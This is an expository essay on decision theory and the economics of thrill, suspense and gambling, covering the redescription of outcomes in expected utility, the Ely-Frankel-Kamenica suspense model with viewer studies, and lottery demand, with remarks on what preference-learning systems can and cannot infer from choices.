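Suppose death scores 0, survival after a safe climb scores 1, and survival after a dangerous climb scores 1.2. The 95 percent route then has an expected utility of 1.14, the safe route 1, and the 80 percent route 0.96. The climber maximises expected utility by taking the 95 percent route.

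Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, defends this kind of move in general. Hammond represents a decision problem as a tree that branches wherever the person acts or chance intervenes. Each path ends in a consequence that includes everything relevant that happened along the way. If it matters that the person broke a resolution, the broken resolution is part of the consequence. The danger of a climb could be included for the same reason. Hammond admits that this makes it a tautology to say that people should judge acts only by their consequences. The doctrine gains content once someone specifies what counts as a consequence, and Hammond would rather argue about that.

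Economists already do something similar with regret. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, notes that the regret theories of the 1980s in effect made the feeling of regret part of each consequence. Megiddo (2011), in *Reexamination of Allais' Paradox, Prospect Theory, and Expected Utility Theory*, goes further and makes how surprising an outcome is, given its prior probability, part of the outcome. On that view, the experiments don't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as long as the outcomes are defined properly.

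In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. A guest may be glad to be handed the largest slice of cake but unwilling to take it. Sen's "comprehensive outcomes" therefore include the act of choosing as well as the slice. This supports describing outcomes broadly, but only partly supports Hammond. In a passage that Hammond quotes, Sen calls such broadening "helpful, even essential" but adds that a gap can remain between judging an act by its consequences and judging it partly by duties. Hammond replies that broadening the description further can close any gap. According to Le Menestrel, Sen also treats the ranking of comprehensive outcomes as necessarily incomplete, whereas expected utility requires a complete ranking.

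### An outcome that nobody can have for certain

John Harsanyi, an economist who relied heavily on expected utility theory in ethics, thought the theory had to exclude the thrill of taking risks. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) complained that people misread the theory's utility functions because they forget that von Neumann and Morgenstern had excluded this thrill. In a 1993 paper that Le Menestrel cites, Harsanyi added that the theory covers only "outcome-oriented attitudes", and that its utilities couldn't measure the size of differences if they included process utility.

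The reason is that the theory uses gambles to set its units of utility. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a weekend at home and a coin toss between a weekend in Paris and a weekend at work. Expected utility theory places the value of home halfway between the values of the other two. But if she also enjoys the toss, her enjoyment adds to the value of the gamble, so home must be above halfway to match it.

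Le Menestrel's own objection is that making "gambling" or "not gambling" an attribute of an outcome leads to a contradiction. Expected utility theory builds gambles by attaching probabilities to outcomes. If an outcome with the attribute "not gambling" has a probability of one half, the person is gambling, so the description is false. The attribute "gambling" also fails, because the theory covers outcomes that are certain, and a person who is certain to get an outcome is not gambling.

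The climber's 1.2 has this defect. In expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome is the score for getting it with certainty. So 1.2 is the score for a dangerous climb that he is sure to survive, which is impossible. The axioms that justify multiplying 0.95 by 1.2 assume that he has preferences about this impossible climb too. Hammond's version has the same problem. One of its axioms requires the theory to handle every logically possible decision tree, and this seems to include a tree with a single branch that ends in "survived a real danger". Hammond could exclude such trees as impossible, but the argument would then have to be checked again without them.

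Some redescriptions are still acceptable. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi considers a man who dislikes caviar now but would love it once he had trained his palate. Harsanyi redescribes the outcome, saying that the man likes caviar eaten with a trained palate and doesn't like it eaten without one. This description causes no difficulty, because a host can serve caviar with certainty to someone who has a trained palate.

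Whether the climber's thrill passes the same test depends on what he wants. Suppose someone hides a net below the hard route. He is sure to survive, and he feels everything he would have felt without the net. If he wants only the feeling, "alive and exhilarated" is an outcome he can have for certain, and it can go into an expected utility calculation like any other. If he wants to have been in real danger, the net prevents that. Harsanyi argues in the same paper that people generally want real things, such as actual love and respect, rather than illusions that would feel the same. Marschak's climber is elated "by the very danger", which could mean that he wants the feeling or the danger itself.

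### If any description is allowed

Even where a redescription makes sense, it may fit any preference. If both routes are labelled only "dangerous", the climber should prefer the one with a 99.9 percent chance of survival to the one with 95 percent, since its expected utility is about 1.20, against 1.14. If he prefers the 95 percent route because he finds the smaller risk boring, the outcome has to include the size of the risk, as in "alive after a 5 percent chance of death". Only one route can lead to that outcome, so the outcome's utility can be any number. To give a route with survival probability p the expected utility s, we can set death at 0 and survival on that route at s/p. This works for every possible ranking of the routes, so even a man who climbed only when his chance of survival was an odd percentage would maximise expected utility.

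Decision theorists saw this problem early. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that with such flexibility in describing outcomes, "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote Tversky, who made a similar complaint about an unrestricted thrill term and warned in 1975 that freely interpreted outcomes leave the theory empty even as a guide to behaviour.

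An example from Sen shows what goes wrong. Offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, a polite guest takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium slice, she takes the small one. This violates a basic rule of consistent choice, that removing an option she didn't pick shouldn't change what she picks. If we instead call the slices "largest", "second largest" and so on, she takes the second largest both times and the violation disappears. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that under the new description the smaller set of options is no longer part of the larger one, so the rule no longer applies.

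Philosophers have replied by restricting which differences between outcomes count. John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That would exclude the man who likes odd percentages, but it doesn't settle the climber's case, because the dispute over Marschak's example is about whether it is rational to prefer some danger. James Dreier objected that even if there is a good reason for a choice, the person may have chosen for a different one. He would instead distinguish outcomes only where the person actually has a preference between them, which one might find out by asking. Baccelli and Mongin think this works for simple cases like the cake, but they doubt that in harder ones people would recognise the theorist's description, or even understand it.

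Their own test is to develop the redescription into a full theory and see whether the puzzling choice follows from it. Regret theories that rely on state-by-state comparisons keep the threatened axiom but don't predict the Allais choices, whereas disappointment theory does predict them, at the expense of the axiom. *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* goes further and argues that consequentialist principles are unacceptable because they leave no room for fairness, guilt, disappointment or regret.

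The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. For example, one could require that a route's appeal to the climber rise to a single peak as the risk grows and then fall. If the climber prefers a 5 percent risk to both no risk and a 20 percent risk, he must then also prefer 20 percent to 30. His choices could refute this prediction, but it comes almost entirely from the constraint rather than from the expected utility rule.

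### Process and consequence as a pair

Le Menestrel's 2001 model keeps the outcomes unchanged but makes behaviours the objects of choice. A behaviour is a pair (a, g(a)), where a is a process that stays under the person's control, such as climbing a particular route, and g(a) is its consequence. A consequence is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. For the hard route, it is life with probability 0.95 and death with probability 0.05.

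The person ranks the processes and, separately, ranks the consequences. Expected utility applies only to the second ranking. For the climber, who prefers life to death, a 100 percent chance of survival beats 95 percent, and 95 beats 80. A third ranking covers the behaviours, and it is the only one that an observer can see, because it shows in what the person chooses. All three rankings must be complete and transitive. One rule, which Le Menestrel calls optimality, connects them:

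if a is at least as good a process as b, and g(a) is at least as good a consequence as g(b), then (a, g(a)) is at least as good a behaviour as (b, g(b))

When one option has the better process and the other has the better consequence, the rule doesn't apply, and a rational person may choose either.

The climber takes the 95 percent route over the safe one, although the safe one has the better consequence. If the safe route were also at least as good a process, then by the rule he could not strictly prefer the 95 percent route. He does prefer it, so he must rank climbing it above climbing the safe route as a process. Similarly, if an observer knows that someone chose the worse process, the observer can infer that the chosen option had the better consequence.

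Le Menestrel therefore disagrees with Marschak about the climber's rationality. The climber still prefers better chances of survival to worse ones, and he is "being prudent" while also being motivated by the thrill of risk. Le Menestrel compares him to an entrepreneur who starts a risky business and then does everything possible to keep it from failing.

For gambling, Le Menestrel uses just two processes, gambling and not gambling. If climbing is treated the same way, all dangerous routes tie as processes, so the climber has to choose among them by survival alone. His choices could contradict this version, which predicts that he takes the 95 percent route over the 80 percent one, as he does, and that he would take a 99.9 percent route over both. It also predicts that if the hard route became slightly safer, say 96 percent, he would still prefer it to the safe route.

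They depend on treating every dangerous climb as the same process, though. If each route counts as its own process, the model allows any transitive ranking of the routes, because we can assume that he ranks the processes exactly as he ranks the behaviours, and then he can never break the optimality rule. This is the same problem as with the man who likes odd percentages, except that the strange preference is now over processes. Treating the thrill as part of the process rather than the outcome solves the logical problem of "not gambling", but somebody still has to decide which differences between routes make them different processes.

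### What his choices leave open

Under the model, we can infer which process a person enjoys more only when they choose the worse consequence. The climber who takes the 95 percent route over the 80 percent one chooses the better consequence, so we can't tell which climb he would enjoy more. He may find the 80 percent route far more exciting but judge that the excitement isn't worth the risk. A hiker who always takes the safe path may dislike danger, or she may love it but value staying alive slightly more.

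The model also doesn't show how strong a preference is. It only ranks processes, so it can't be used to work out how many percentage points of survival the thrill is worth to the mountaineer. Measuring that would require varying the process and the consequence independently, which is impossible here because no dangerous route has certain survival.

The observer must also already know how the climber ranks the consequences. It seems reasonable to assume that he prefers life to death, but he may think the hard route is 99.9 percent safe. In that case his choice shows a much weaker taste for danger than it appears to, and correcting his belief might lead him to take the easy route. The process also includes more than danger, so unless the easy route has the same rock and the same view, he may have chosen the hard one for its scenery. Finally, the model assumes finished rankings, but he had to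 choose a route whether or not he had made up his mind. Sen stresses that people often have to act before they have finished judging.

The mountaineer may not endorse his preference for the process, even if it has been inferred correctly. Harsanyi describes how people take up an activity as a means and come to value it for its own sake, like an engineering student who learns mathematics for her calculations and ends up fascinated by it. This often makes life better, but it can also lead people to centre their lives on making money or keeping fit when they wouldn't want to if they were well informed. Either could happen to a climber who started for the exercise.

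Researchers can get around some of these limits with evidence other than choices. Frey and colleagues' research on procedural utility includes studies of the self-employed. In *The Value of Autonomy*, Benz and Frey found in data from 23 countries that the self-employed are substantially more satisfied with their work than employees, and they attribute the difference to greater autonomy. Pay doesn't seem to explain it, since Benz and Frey report in *Being Independent Raises Happiness at Work* that the self-employed earn lower wages, if anything. They also use German and British surveys that follow the same people over time to rule out that the self-employed are just more cheerful by nature.

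Lower pay here corresponds to the climber's lower chance of survival, but the satisfaction reports provide information that his choice of route can't. Fuchs-Schündeln (2009), in *On preferences for being self-employed*, goes further in separating preferences from choices. To study whether everyone values independence at work equally, she used German reunification to classify people by their taste for it, without looking at which jobs they chose or asking them about independence. Inferring the taste from their choice of job would have been circular.

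### Deciding what counts as an option

Someone has to settle all this before a learner can fit a score to choices, usually by deciding what to record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the climber picks the 95 percent route over the safe one nine times in ten, and over the 80 percent one nine times in ten as well. Three learners get the same number of choices from each pair and use the logistic formula, but they represent the routes differently. The last column gives each learner's predicted chance that he would pick a new 99.9 percent route over his usual one.

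| What the learner records about a route | What it infers | Chance he takes the 99.9% route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of survival | He cares a little about survival and often chooses badly | 58% |
| The chance of survival, and whether there is any danger | He cares a lot about survival, and danger is worth 20 percentage points of it to him | 67% |
| Which route it is | He likes the 95% route best | No prediction |

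The first learner can detect a problem, because no single weight on survival fits both habits. Its best compromise predicts that he will take the 95 percent route over the safe one only 41 percent of the time. If it treats the remaining mismatch as error, as the formula allows, it will keep steering him towards the safe path.

The second and third learners both fit perfectly. An assistant that relied on the second would offer to fix a rope that raises the mountaineer's chance of survival to 99.9 percent, while the third implies nothing about the rope. Offering him the 99.9 percent route a few dozen times would be a fair test. If he takes it about two times in three, the second description predicts his choices well. If he stays with his usual route, the amount of danger matters to him and the learner has to record it.

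Sometimes a learner has to record what else was offered, as well as the features of the option itself. In another example of Sen's that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, a woman accepts an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's home, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because she has learned something about her host from the offer. A learner that records both invitations simply as "tea" will wrongly treat her choices as contradictory.

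The hidden net is harder to test because, as far as the climber knows, every climb that felt dangerous was dangerous. His past choices therefore fit a love of the feeling of danger and a love of the danger itself equally well. A learner that records only "dangerous climb" can't represent the difference, and an assistant built on it might put up the net without asking him.

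## The viewer of a close match

A tennis fan with no bet on a match and no favourite player may stay up past midnight to see how it ends. Nothing she does the next day depends on who wins, and she could read the result at breakfast. Unlike the mountaineer, who had to weigh his thrill against his chance of survival, she gives up only some sleep.

She stays up for information that she can't use to make any decision, which economists call non-instrumental information. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models why people want it. In the model, a viewer's enjoyment depends on how her beliefs about the result change while she watches.

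### Two formulas

We can divide the match into periods, such as points, rounds or minutes, and write μₜ for the viewer's estimate, after period t, of one player's chance of winning. Suspense is how much she expects this estimate to change in the next period, and surprise is how much it changed in the period just ended.

suspense at t = √( Eₜ[ Σ (μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)² ] )

surprise at t = √( Σ (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)² )

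The sum Σ runs over the possible winners, and Eₜ is the average over everything that could happen next, weighted by its probability. The total for the match is the sum over all periods. The square root is a baseline, but the model allows any function that rises more and more slowly. The viewer updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, so she can't expect them to move in either direction on average. If she reads a mystery and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the butler did it, he must turn out to be guilty in nine out of ten such novels.

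Suppose two teams are level and the next round settles the match. Each team's chance will go from 0.5 to 0 or 1, which is a squared change of 0.25 whichever team wins. Adding the two teams gives 0.5, and the square root is about 0.71. Now suppose that one team already has a 90 percent chance. Its chance will probably rise by 0.1 but may fall by 0.9, so

suspense = √( 2 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) ) = √0.18 ≈ 0.42

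In the level match, the surprise will be 0.71 whoever wins. In the other match, it will be 0.14 if the favourite wins and 1.27 if the underdog does.

Surprise depends only on what happened, but suspense also depends on what could have happened. In a second match, the favourite's chance of winning might also rise from 0.9 to 1, but with a fall to 0.8 as the worst that could have happened. The recorded chances and the surprise would be the same in both matches. The suspense in the second would be 0.14, a third of the 0.42 in the first, because the favourite's chance could not have fallen straight to 0.

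### Why a score for each result can't represent this taste

Two evenly matched players can settle a contest by playing four rounds or by having the umpire toss a coin. Each player has an even chance of winning either way, so the expected score is the same for both methods, whatever scores are attached to the two possible results. A viewer who prefers the four rounds therefore can't be maximising the expected value of any score attached to final results. This holds even if she wants one player to win, because that wish adds the same amount to both methods. Like a gambler who prefers two draws to one, she breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

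Ely and colleagues' model also quantifies how much more the four rounds are worth. As long as the viewer knows the result by the end, the expected squared movements of her beliefs add up to the same total, which is 0.5 for an even contest. The organiser can only choose how to spread it over time. A coin toss uses it all at once, for a suspense of √0.5, or 0.71. Four equal instalments give √0.125, or 0.35, each time and 1.41 altogether. Revealing everything at once produces the least possible suspense and surprise, so a spoiler always does harm in this model.

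Nicholas Christenfeld and Jonathan Leavitt reported in 2011 that readers enjoyed stories more with spoilers. Ely and colleagues reply that this held only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, not when they worked it into the text, so the readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

A learner can still represent the viewer's taste with a reward function if the function's inputs include her beliefs. Surprise depends on her current and previous beliefs. Suspense depends on her current belief, every belief that the next event could produce, and the probability of each. In a sport, the score and the rules often give a good approximation of these beliefs. Ely and colleagues also suggest measuring beliefs with prediction markets, or by paying readers of a mystery to guess the murderer after each chapter.

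Suspense depends on the viewer's own beliefs about the result. If she has already seen the result in a headline, a recording of the match has no suspense for her, though it may have plenty for her sister watching with her. A learner that gives each recording a fixed score will be wrong about one of the sisters.

### Learning early, learning late and learning slowly

David Kreps and Evan Porteus had already studied people who care when uncertainty ends. Their 1978 axioms allow preferences for either early or late news. One student may want her exam mark today and another may want it after her holiday, although neither can change it. Ely and colleagues' viewer doesn't care about the date itself. If the whole result comes out at once, she gets a suspense of 0.71 whether that happens in the first round or the last, and she would rather have the news in instalments. Other economists have modelled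 people who prefer to hear everything in one go.

In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy applied Kreps and Porteus's framework to anticipatory feelings, the emotions people have while waiting to learn an outcome. They pointed out that a fan might bet on her favourite team to make watching the match more suspenseful. A learner that saw only the bet might infer that she wanted the winnings, or liked risk in general, and offer her a bet on a match she had no plans to watch.

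Anticipation also covers pleasures that aren't suspense. The woman who daydreams for three days about her lottery ticket learns nothing until the draw, so her beliefs don't change and her suspense is zero until just before it. Even then, with a jackpot chance of 1 in 300 million, the formula puts her suspense at about 0.00008. The model allows a heavy weight on the jackpot, which would raise that figure, but her pleasure seems to come from hoping rather than from watching her hope change.

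Changes in belief can also be unpleasant. Ely and colleagues note that someone awaiting the outcome of surgery is in no mood for entertainment, and that someone with nothing at stake may feel little suspense. The formula could assign the same suspense to a family outside an operating theatre and a crowd at a penalty shoot-out, so a learner with only the formula could not identify which group to spare from it.

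### Rarer and larger reversals

Since each extra bit of suspense within a period counts for less than the last, a designer maximises total suspense by spreading it evenly across periods. With two possible results, only one pattern does this. The table shows that pattern for a four-chapter mystery in which the accused is equally likely to be guilty or innocent at the start.

| Chapter | Chance of the likelier verdict after the chapter | Chance that the chapter reverses the verdict | Fall in the old verdict's chance if it does |
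| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | No verdict to reverse yet | – |
| 2 | 85% | 15% | 60 points |
| 3 | 93% | 9% | 79 points |
| 4 | 100% | 7% | 93 points |

Each chapter has a suspense of 0.35. The evidence usually confirms what the reader already thinks, and reversals become rarer and larger as the book goes on. In the last chapter the reader is 93 percent sure, so there is still a 7 percent chance that she is wrong.

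Ely and colleagues conclude that most existing sports can't be suspense-optimal. Under the optimal pattern, uncertainty about the result only falls, but in football (soccer) a trailing team can equalise and make the result more uncertain again. They describe a game that would fit the pattern, in which the last team to score wins and the goal shrinks as time passes.

Under the best pattern for surprise, beliefs move up and down in small steps while much of the match remains, and the result may become clear before the end. A writer who aims at surprise therefore has to publish some dull books in which the first suspect did it. Without them, readers would learn to expect a twist and would no longer be surprised by it. Ely and colleagues suspect that competition between writers makes it harder to keep publishing the dull books. A writer who aims at suspense doesn't need them, because under the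 best pattern for suspense every book is equally suspenseful.

A longer series spreads information about the winner over more games, but it also makes the better team more likely to win, which leaves viewers less to find out. If the better team wins 70 percent of single games, a best-of-five series maximises both suspense and surprise. If it wins 60 percent, the best length is 23 games.

### Time in the casino

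Ely and colleagues offer a reason why people spend time in casinos, whereas economists have mostly asked why they spend money there. A gambler could replace a weekend of small bets with one large bet with the same odds of each final result, but she wouldn't see the cards and spins along the way. They simulated 20,000 blackjack visits by a gambler who arrives with $100 and plays $10 hands until she has $200 or nothing. After each card, they recalculated her chance of leaving with $200. Letting her double her bet or split a pair into two hands, as all Las Vegas casinos do, raised both suspense and surprise. This doesn't show that casinos chose the rules for that reason, since the same options improve a skilled player's odds.

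Suspense also doesn't explain why the man bets on odd and even at once. His spin has a suspense of about 0.23, compared with 0.71 for a bet on odd alone.

Ely and colleagues mention another explanation for the long weekend, by Nicholas Barberis, in which gamblers give distorted weights to probabilities. Their later choices therefore depart from their earlier plans, and casinos exploit the mismatch. A gambler who stays because he has broken his plan to leave may play at the same table for just as long as one who stays for the suspense.

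### When viewers leave a stream

In *Suspense and Surprise in Media Product Design*, Simonov, Ursu and Zheng (2022) tested the model on Twitch, a website where people watch others play video games. They followed 104 professional games of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive over three weeks in 2019, with about 1.39 million viewers. Two teams of five play up to 30 rounds, and the first to reach 16 round wins wins the game.

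Simonov and colleagues collected round-by-round records of 95,348 past games to estimate what a well-informed viewer would believe at each score. Their main estimates use the 35,195 games played after a rule change in May 2019. At 3–6, for instance, the trailing team won 29 percent of the time. Winning the next round would raise its chance to 36 percent and losing it would lower it to 23 percent, which gives a suspense of 0.09, about the same as the median round. The highest value was 0.35, at 15–14, rather than 0.71, because the leading team still has overtime if it loses the round.

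They then compared rounds at the same stage of different games. After 20 rounds, one game may stand at 10–10 and another at 6–14, partly by luck. They also adjusted for everything that stays constant within a game, such as the teams' fame. An increase in suspense of one standard deviation cut the share of viewers who left during a round by 0.27 percentage points. The average share was 4.7 percent, so about one in seventeen of the viewers who would have left stayed. Surprise had no detectable effect.

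People who had not yet joined a stream served as a placebo group. Twitch didn't show them the score, so suspense could not affect them directly. If suspenseful rounds happened to come at popular hours, or if friends spread the word, more people would have joined too. Simonov and colleagues found no detectable effect on joining, but in their preferred version, the estimate for joining was nearly half the size of the estimate for staying, with a wide margin of error. They could rule out equal effects in only four of eight versions.

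These small effects build up over a game. In a simulation, the most suspenseful 30-round game in the sample ended with 101 percent more viewers than it began with, and the least suspenseful game of that length ended with 79 percent more. The actual audience growth of 30-round games ranged from about 20 to 263 percent. Simonov and colleagues measure the importance of suspense by dividing the simulated gap of 22 percentage points by the width of that range, which gives 9.2 percent. This measure uses only the highest and lowest values, so it doesn't mean that suspense explains 9.2 percent of the differences between ordinary games.

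### Tennis, football and basketball

Studies of television audiences reach a different conclusion about surprise. Bizzozero, Flepp and Franck (2016), in *The importance of suspense and surprise in entertainment demand*, studied 80 men's singles matches at Wimbledon minute by minute. Both suspense and surprise drew viewers, surprise more strongly, and both mattered more late in a match. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *Unscripted Drama*, found effects of both in nearly 50,000 minutes of English Premier League football, and also of shock, which they define as the gap between the current odds and the odds before kick-off. If a weak team has led since the fifth minute, shock can stay high without any new surprise.

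In *Entertainment Demand from Expectations*, Kaplan and Zorrilla (2022) studied two seasons of American professional basketball. Like the Twitch study, they found that only suspense had an effect. Ely and colleagues had named basketball as a sport with lots of surprise, because the odds shift a little with every basket. The figures below for Wimbledon and the Premier League are as Kaplan and Zorrilla report them.

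| Study | Effect of one standard deviation more suspense | Effect of one standard deviation more surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simonov and colleagues, Twitch | 0.27 points fewer viewers leave per round | None detected |
| Kaplan and Zorrilla, basketball | Audience 2.5 to 2.9% larger | None detected |
| Bizzozero and colleagues, Wimbledon | 1,260 more viewers per minute | 2,630 more viewers per minute |
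| Buraimo and colleagues, Premier League | Audience 1.2% larger, for a rise in both | (Included at left) |

Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson (2025) write in *Suspense and Surprise in European Football* that this literature consistently finds that both suspense and surprise matter. The Twitch and basketball results for surprise don't support that.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. A total audience includes both people who stay and people who have just tuned in. When Simonov and colleagues analysed total viewers instead of departures, surprise seemed to matter on Twitch too, although the effect halved and became only marginally significant once they accounted for suspense. The two are hard to separate because an upset often makes a match closer. Television viewers can also switch on after hearing that a champion is in trouble, which would make surprise look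 important at Wimbledon even if nobody already watching cared about it. But basketball is televised too, so late arrivals alone may not explain the disagreement. Kaplan and Zorrilla had ratings only for 15-minute blocks, long enough for many small surprises to cancel out, so they may have missed an effect that would show up in minute-by-minute figures. Nobody seems to have applied the same method to all four sports.

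A null result for surprise is also weaker evidence about taste than it appears. By the time a viewer decides whether to watch the next round, the last surprise is over, so if she loves surprise, she should stay when she expects more of it. Kaplan and Zorrilla prove that when surprise is measured as a squared distance, suspense is exactly expected surprise. With the square roots restored, the two can differ, but they hardly do in an ordinary Counter-Strike round. At a score of 3–6, suspense and the average surprise from the next round are both 0.09. A viewer who cared only about surprise would therefore stay and leave at nearly the same moments as one who cared only about suspense. The Twitch data show that people stay when their beliefs are about to change, but can't show whether they enjoy the suspense or the surprise.

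*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* describes an experiment in which people reported how much suspense they felt while playing a game based on blackjack, with rules that varied how suspense rose and fell. Ely and colleagues' definition explained the players' feelings, while most of the simpler rules of thumb tested could not explain the timing of suspense across different versions of the game. This supports the formula as a description of the feeling. The researchers also proposed a test of whether people play longer in order to have the feeling, but did not run it.

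### Supplying more suspense

The Twitch study was partly a guide for designers. Counter-Strike teams buy weapons with in-game money, and a team that keeps losing gets a larger allowance. Before May 2019, a single win reset the allowance, so a team that lost four rounds, won one and lost again got 1,400 dollars per player. Valve, the game's developer, changed the rule so that a win only reduced the count of losses by one, which gave the same team 2,900 dollars per player. Losing teams found it easier to come back, and suspense rose by 6.3 percent per round. Simonov and colleagues had no audience figures from before the change, so they used their model to estimate that the change increased viewing by 4.1 percent.

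Simonov and colleagues then simulated a rule that would move each team's chance of winning a round halfway towards 50 percent. Games would last one round longer on average, and second-half viewing would rise by 8.4 percent. Showing the score to people choosing a stream would increase overall viewing by 1.3 percent. They recommend that platforms rank even unrelated programmes by suspense, and suggest running advertisements at the most suspenseful moments.

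A system rewarded for viewing could arrive at similar advice without the formula. If it could adjust the rules or choose the matches, it would find by trial and error that people stay for close ones. It could then go too far in making matches close, because the estimates come from viewers reacting to different scores under rules they accepted as fair. If the system kept helping whichever team was behind, each round would come to resemble a coin toss, and a viewer who had come to see good play might lose interest. The formula wouldn't capture that loss because it doesn't include skill.

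Recorded matches raise a further problem, because recommending a match reveals something about how it went. Ely and colleagues point out that if a sports channel shows only comeback victories, nobody is surprised by the comeback. A system that recommends only the most dramatic recordings would teach its users to expect a team leading by ten to lose its lead. To keep the drama, it would have to recommend some one-sided matches too, but ranking each match by its own viewing figures gives it no reason to do so.

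Even if the suspense is real and the match is fair, the viewing data record only when people joined and left. Suspense had the most effect on casual viewers, who had joined after the start and were more likely to leave. A one-standard-deviation increase in suspense kept an extra 0.59 percent of them watching each round, against 0.13 percent of those who had been there from the beginning. One casual viewer may have happened on the best match she saw all year. Another may have meant to watch for ten minutes and gone to bed at two, annoyed with herself. They look the same in the data, and a system rewarded for viewing would do as much to keep one as the other. The basic model can't distinguish them either, since it counts more periods as more enjoyment unless the modeller adds a penalty for time.

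Someone could let viewers choose a stopping time before the match and see whether those who watched past it set one again the next week, or ask them about it the next morning. Götz, Stieger and colleagues showed that viewers can be questioned even during play, using a phone app to track the moods of 251 German spectators during the 2018 football World Cup. But those moods varied strongly with how Germany was doing, so the answers would need careful interpretation. A fan whose team has just lost 16–14 may call it a horrible evening and still want the next match to be as close.

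## The lottery buyer and the slot-machine player

The tennis fan who stayed up past midnight gave up sleep for suspense, whereas gamblers spend money on it. Lockwood and colleagues report that Americans spent 87 billion dollars on state lotteries in 2019, or 679 dollars per household. Americans spend more on lottery tickets than on music, sports tickets, cinema tickets, books and video games combined.

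When the University of Chicago polled leading economists on whether state lotteries increase social welfare, 23 percent agreed, 28 percent disagreed, and 45 percent were uncertain or had no opinion. Much depends on why people buy tickets. If they enjoy the days before the draw, a ticket is a cheap amusement that also raises money for the state. If they misjudge the odds or can't stop, the state is profiting from their mistakes or compulsion. Lockwood and colleagues used ticket sales and a national survey to try to measure how much lottery play comes from each.

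### What rollovers and price rises show

When nobody wins the jackpot in Mega Millions or Powerball, the prize money rolls over to the next draw. In 2014, rollovers caused the Powerball jackpot to vary between $24 million and $237 million in present value. At that year's odds, the jackpot added from about $0.15 to $1.25 to a ticket's expected value.

Sales rise with the jackpot, but the jackpot also rises with sales, so simply comparing large and small draws would slightly overstate the jackpot's effect on sales. For a given number of ticket buyers, only chance decides whether one of them wins. Lockwood and colleagues therefore held constant the jackpot that could have been forecast before the previous draw, and used only the variation from whether the prize then rolled over, across 2,035 draws between June 2010 and February 2020.

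In California the second prize rolls over, as the jackpot does, because the state's supreme court ruled that lottery players may play against one another but not against the house. In 2014, the second prize in Powerball there varied from $183,000 to $7.7 million, and its expected value per ticket varied from about 3 cents to a dollar. In some draws its expected value was higher than the jackpot's.

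To estimate the effect of price, Lockwood and colleagues used the two times a game doubled its ticket price from 1 dollar to 2, Powerball in January 2012 and Mega Millions in late 2017. Both games also raised their jackpots, and the researchers adjusted for that.

They express the results as semi-elasticities. A semi-elasticity here is the change in the natural logarithm of sales for each extra dollar.

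| What increases | Semi-elasticity | What it means for sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value of the jackpot | About 1.7 | 10 cents more per ticket raises sales by about 19% |
| Expected value of the second prize | Indistinguishable from zero | No detectable change |
| Ticket price | About −0.5 | Going from $1 to $2 lowers sales by about 39% |

Higher jackpots hardly affected the sales of other lottery games, so buyers weren't just switching tickets.

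The gap between 1.7 and 0.5 is odd. To add a dollar to the expected value of a 1-in-300-million jackpot, the organisers have to add 300 million dollars to the prize. Someone who used the true odds, and who valued extra money no more after a win than before it, would respond at least as strongly to a dollar off the price. Buyers responded 3.4 times as strongly to the jackpot. Lockwood and colleagues connect this ratio to what goes on in the buyer's decision:

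ζ(jackpot) / |ζ(price)| = (Φ / π) × m′(w)

The two ζ's are the semi-elasticities. π is the true probability of winning, Φ is the weight the jackpot has in her decision, and m′(w) is the value of one more dollar to someone who has just won w, compared with a dollar today. If an extra dollar were worth as much after a win as it is today, Φ would be 3.4 times π. But an extra dollar means little to someone who has just won tens of millions. Lockwood and colleagues assume that utility is the logarithm of wealth, which makes an extra dollar of jackpot worth only a cent or two, so the weight has to be much larger to explain the same sales. They estimate it at 221 times the true probability (230 in a 2022 draft). People buy as if their chance of the jackpot were about 1 in 1.4 million.

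### Several motives behind one weight

Some people may overestimate their chances 221-fold, but enjoyment could lead to the same purchases. One buyer might believe that her chance of winning is π̃ when it is really π, while another knows the odds and enjoys imagining the win. In one of Lockwood and colleagues' examples, the pleasure of imagining works like extra weight on the prize, so the second buyer's weight is (1 + φ)π, where φ measures how much she enjoys it. If π̃ is 221π and φ is 220, the two women buy the same number of tickets at every price and every jackpot.

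A woman who overestimates how happy the money would make her could behave the same way. So could one who enjoys the thrill today and gives too little thought to the groceries she will go without on Thursday. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, choices alone cannot identify a person's preferences.

The flat response to the second prize doesn't settle the question either. People may daydream only about the jackpot, or they may not know what the second prize is, since billboards advertise the jackpot and Californians have to work out the second prize from the previous draw. On two other occasions, the jackpot became much harder to win while the ticket price stayed the same. Lockwood and colleagues found no effect on sales after adjusting for the size of the jackpot. Daydreaming or ignorance could explain this too, since longer odds don't spoil a daydream and a buyer who never knew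 the odds wouldn't notice the change.

### Asking about arithmetic and fun

Lockwood and colleagues therefore used a survey. In April 2020, 2,879 Americans from a randomly selected national panel gave usable answers about their lottery spending and themselves. Respondents rated how much fun the lottery seemed and how much they enjoyed thinking about life after a win. They also answered questions meant to detect six possible biases.

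| Possible bias | Question | Answer that counts as unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak self-control | Do you play too little, too much or the right amount? | The right amount |
| Financial illiteracy | Eight questions on finance and arithmetic | All eight correct |
| Statistical mistakes | How coin tosses behave, and what some simple lotteries are worth on average | The best score in the sample |
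| Overconfidence | How much would you win back per $1,000 spent, and how much would the average player? | The same amount |
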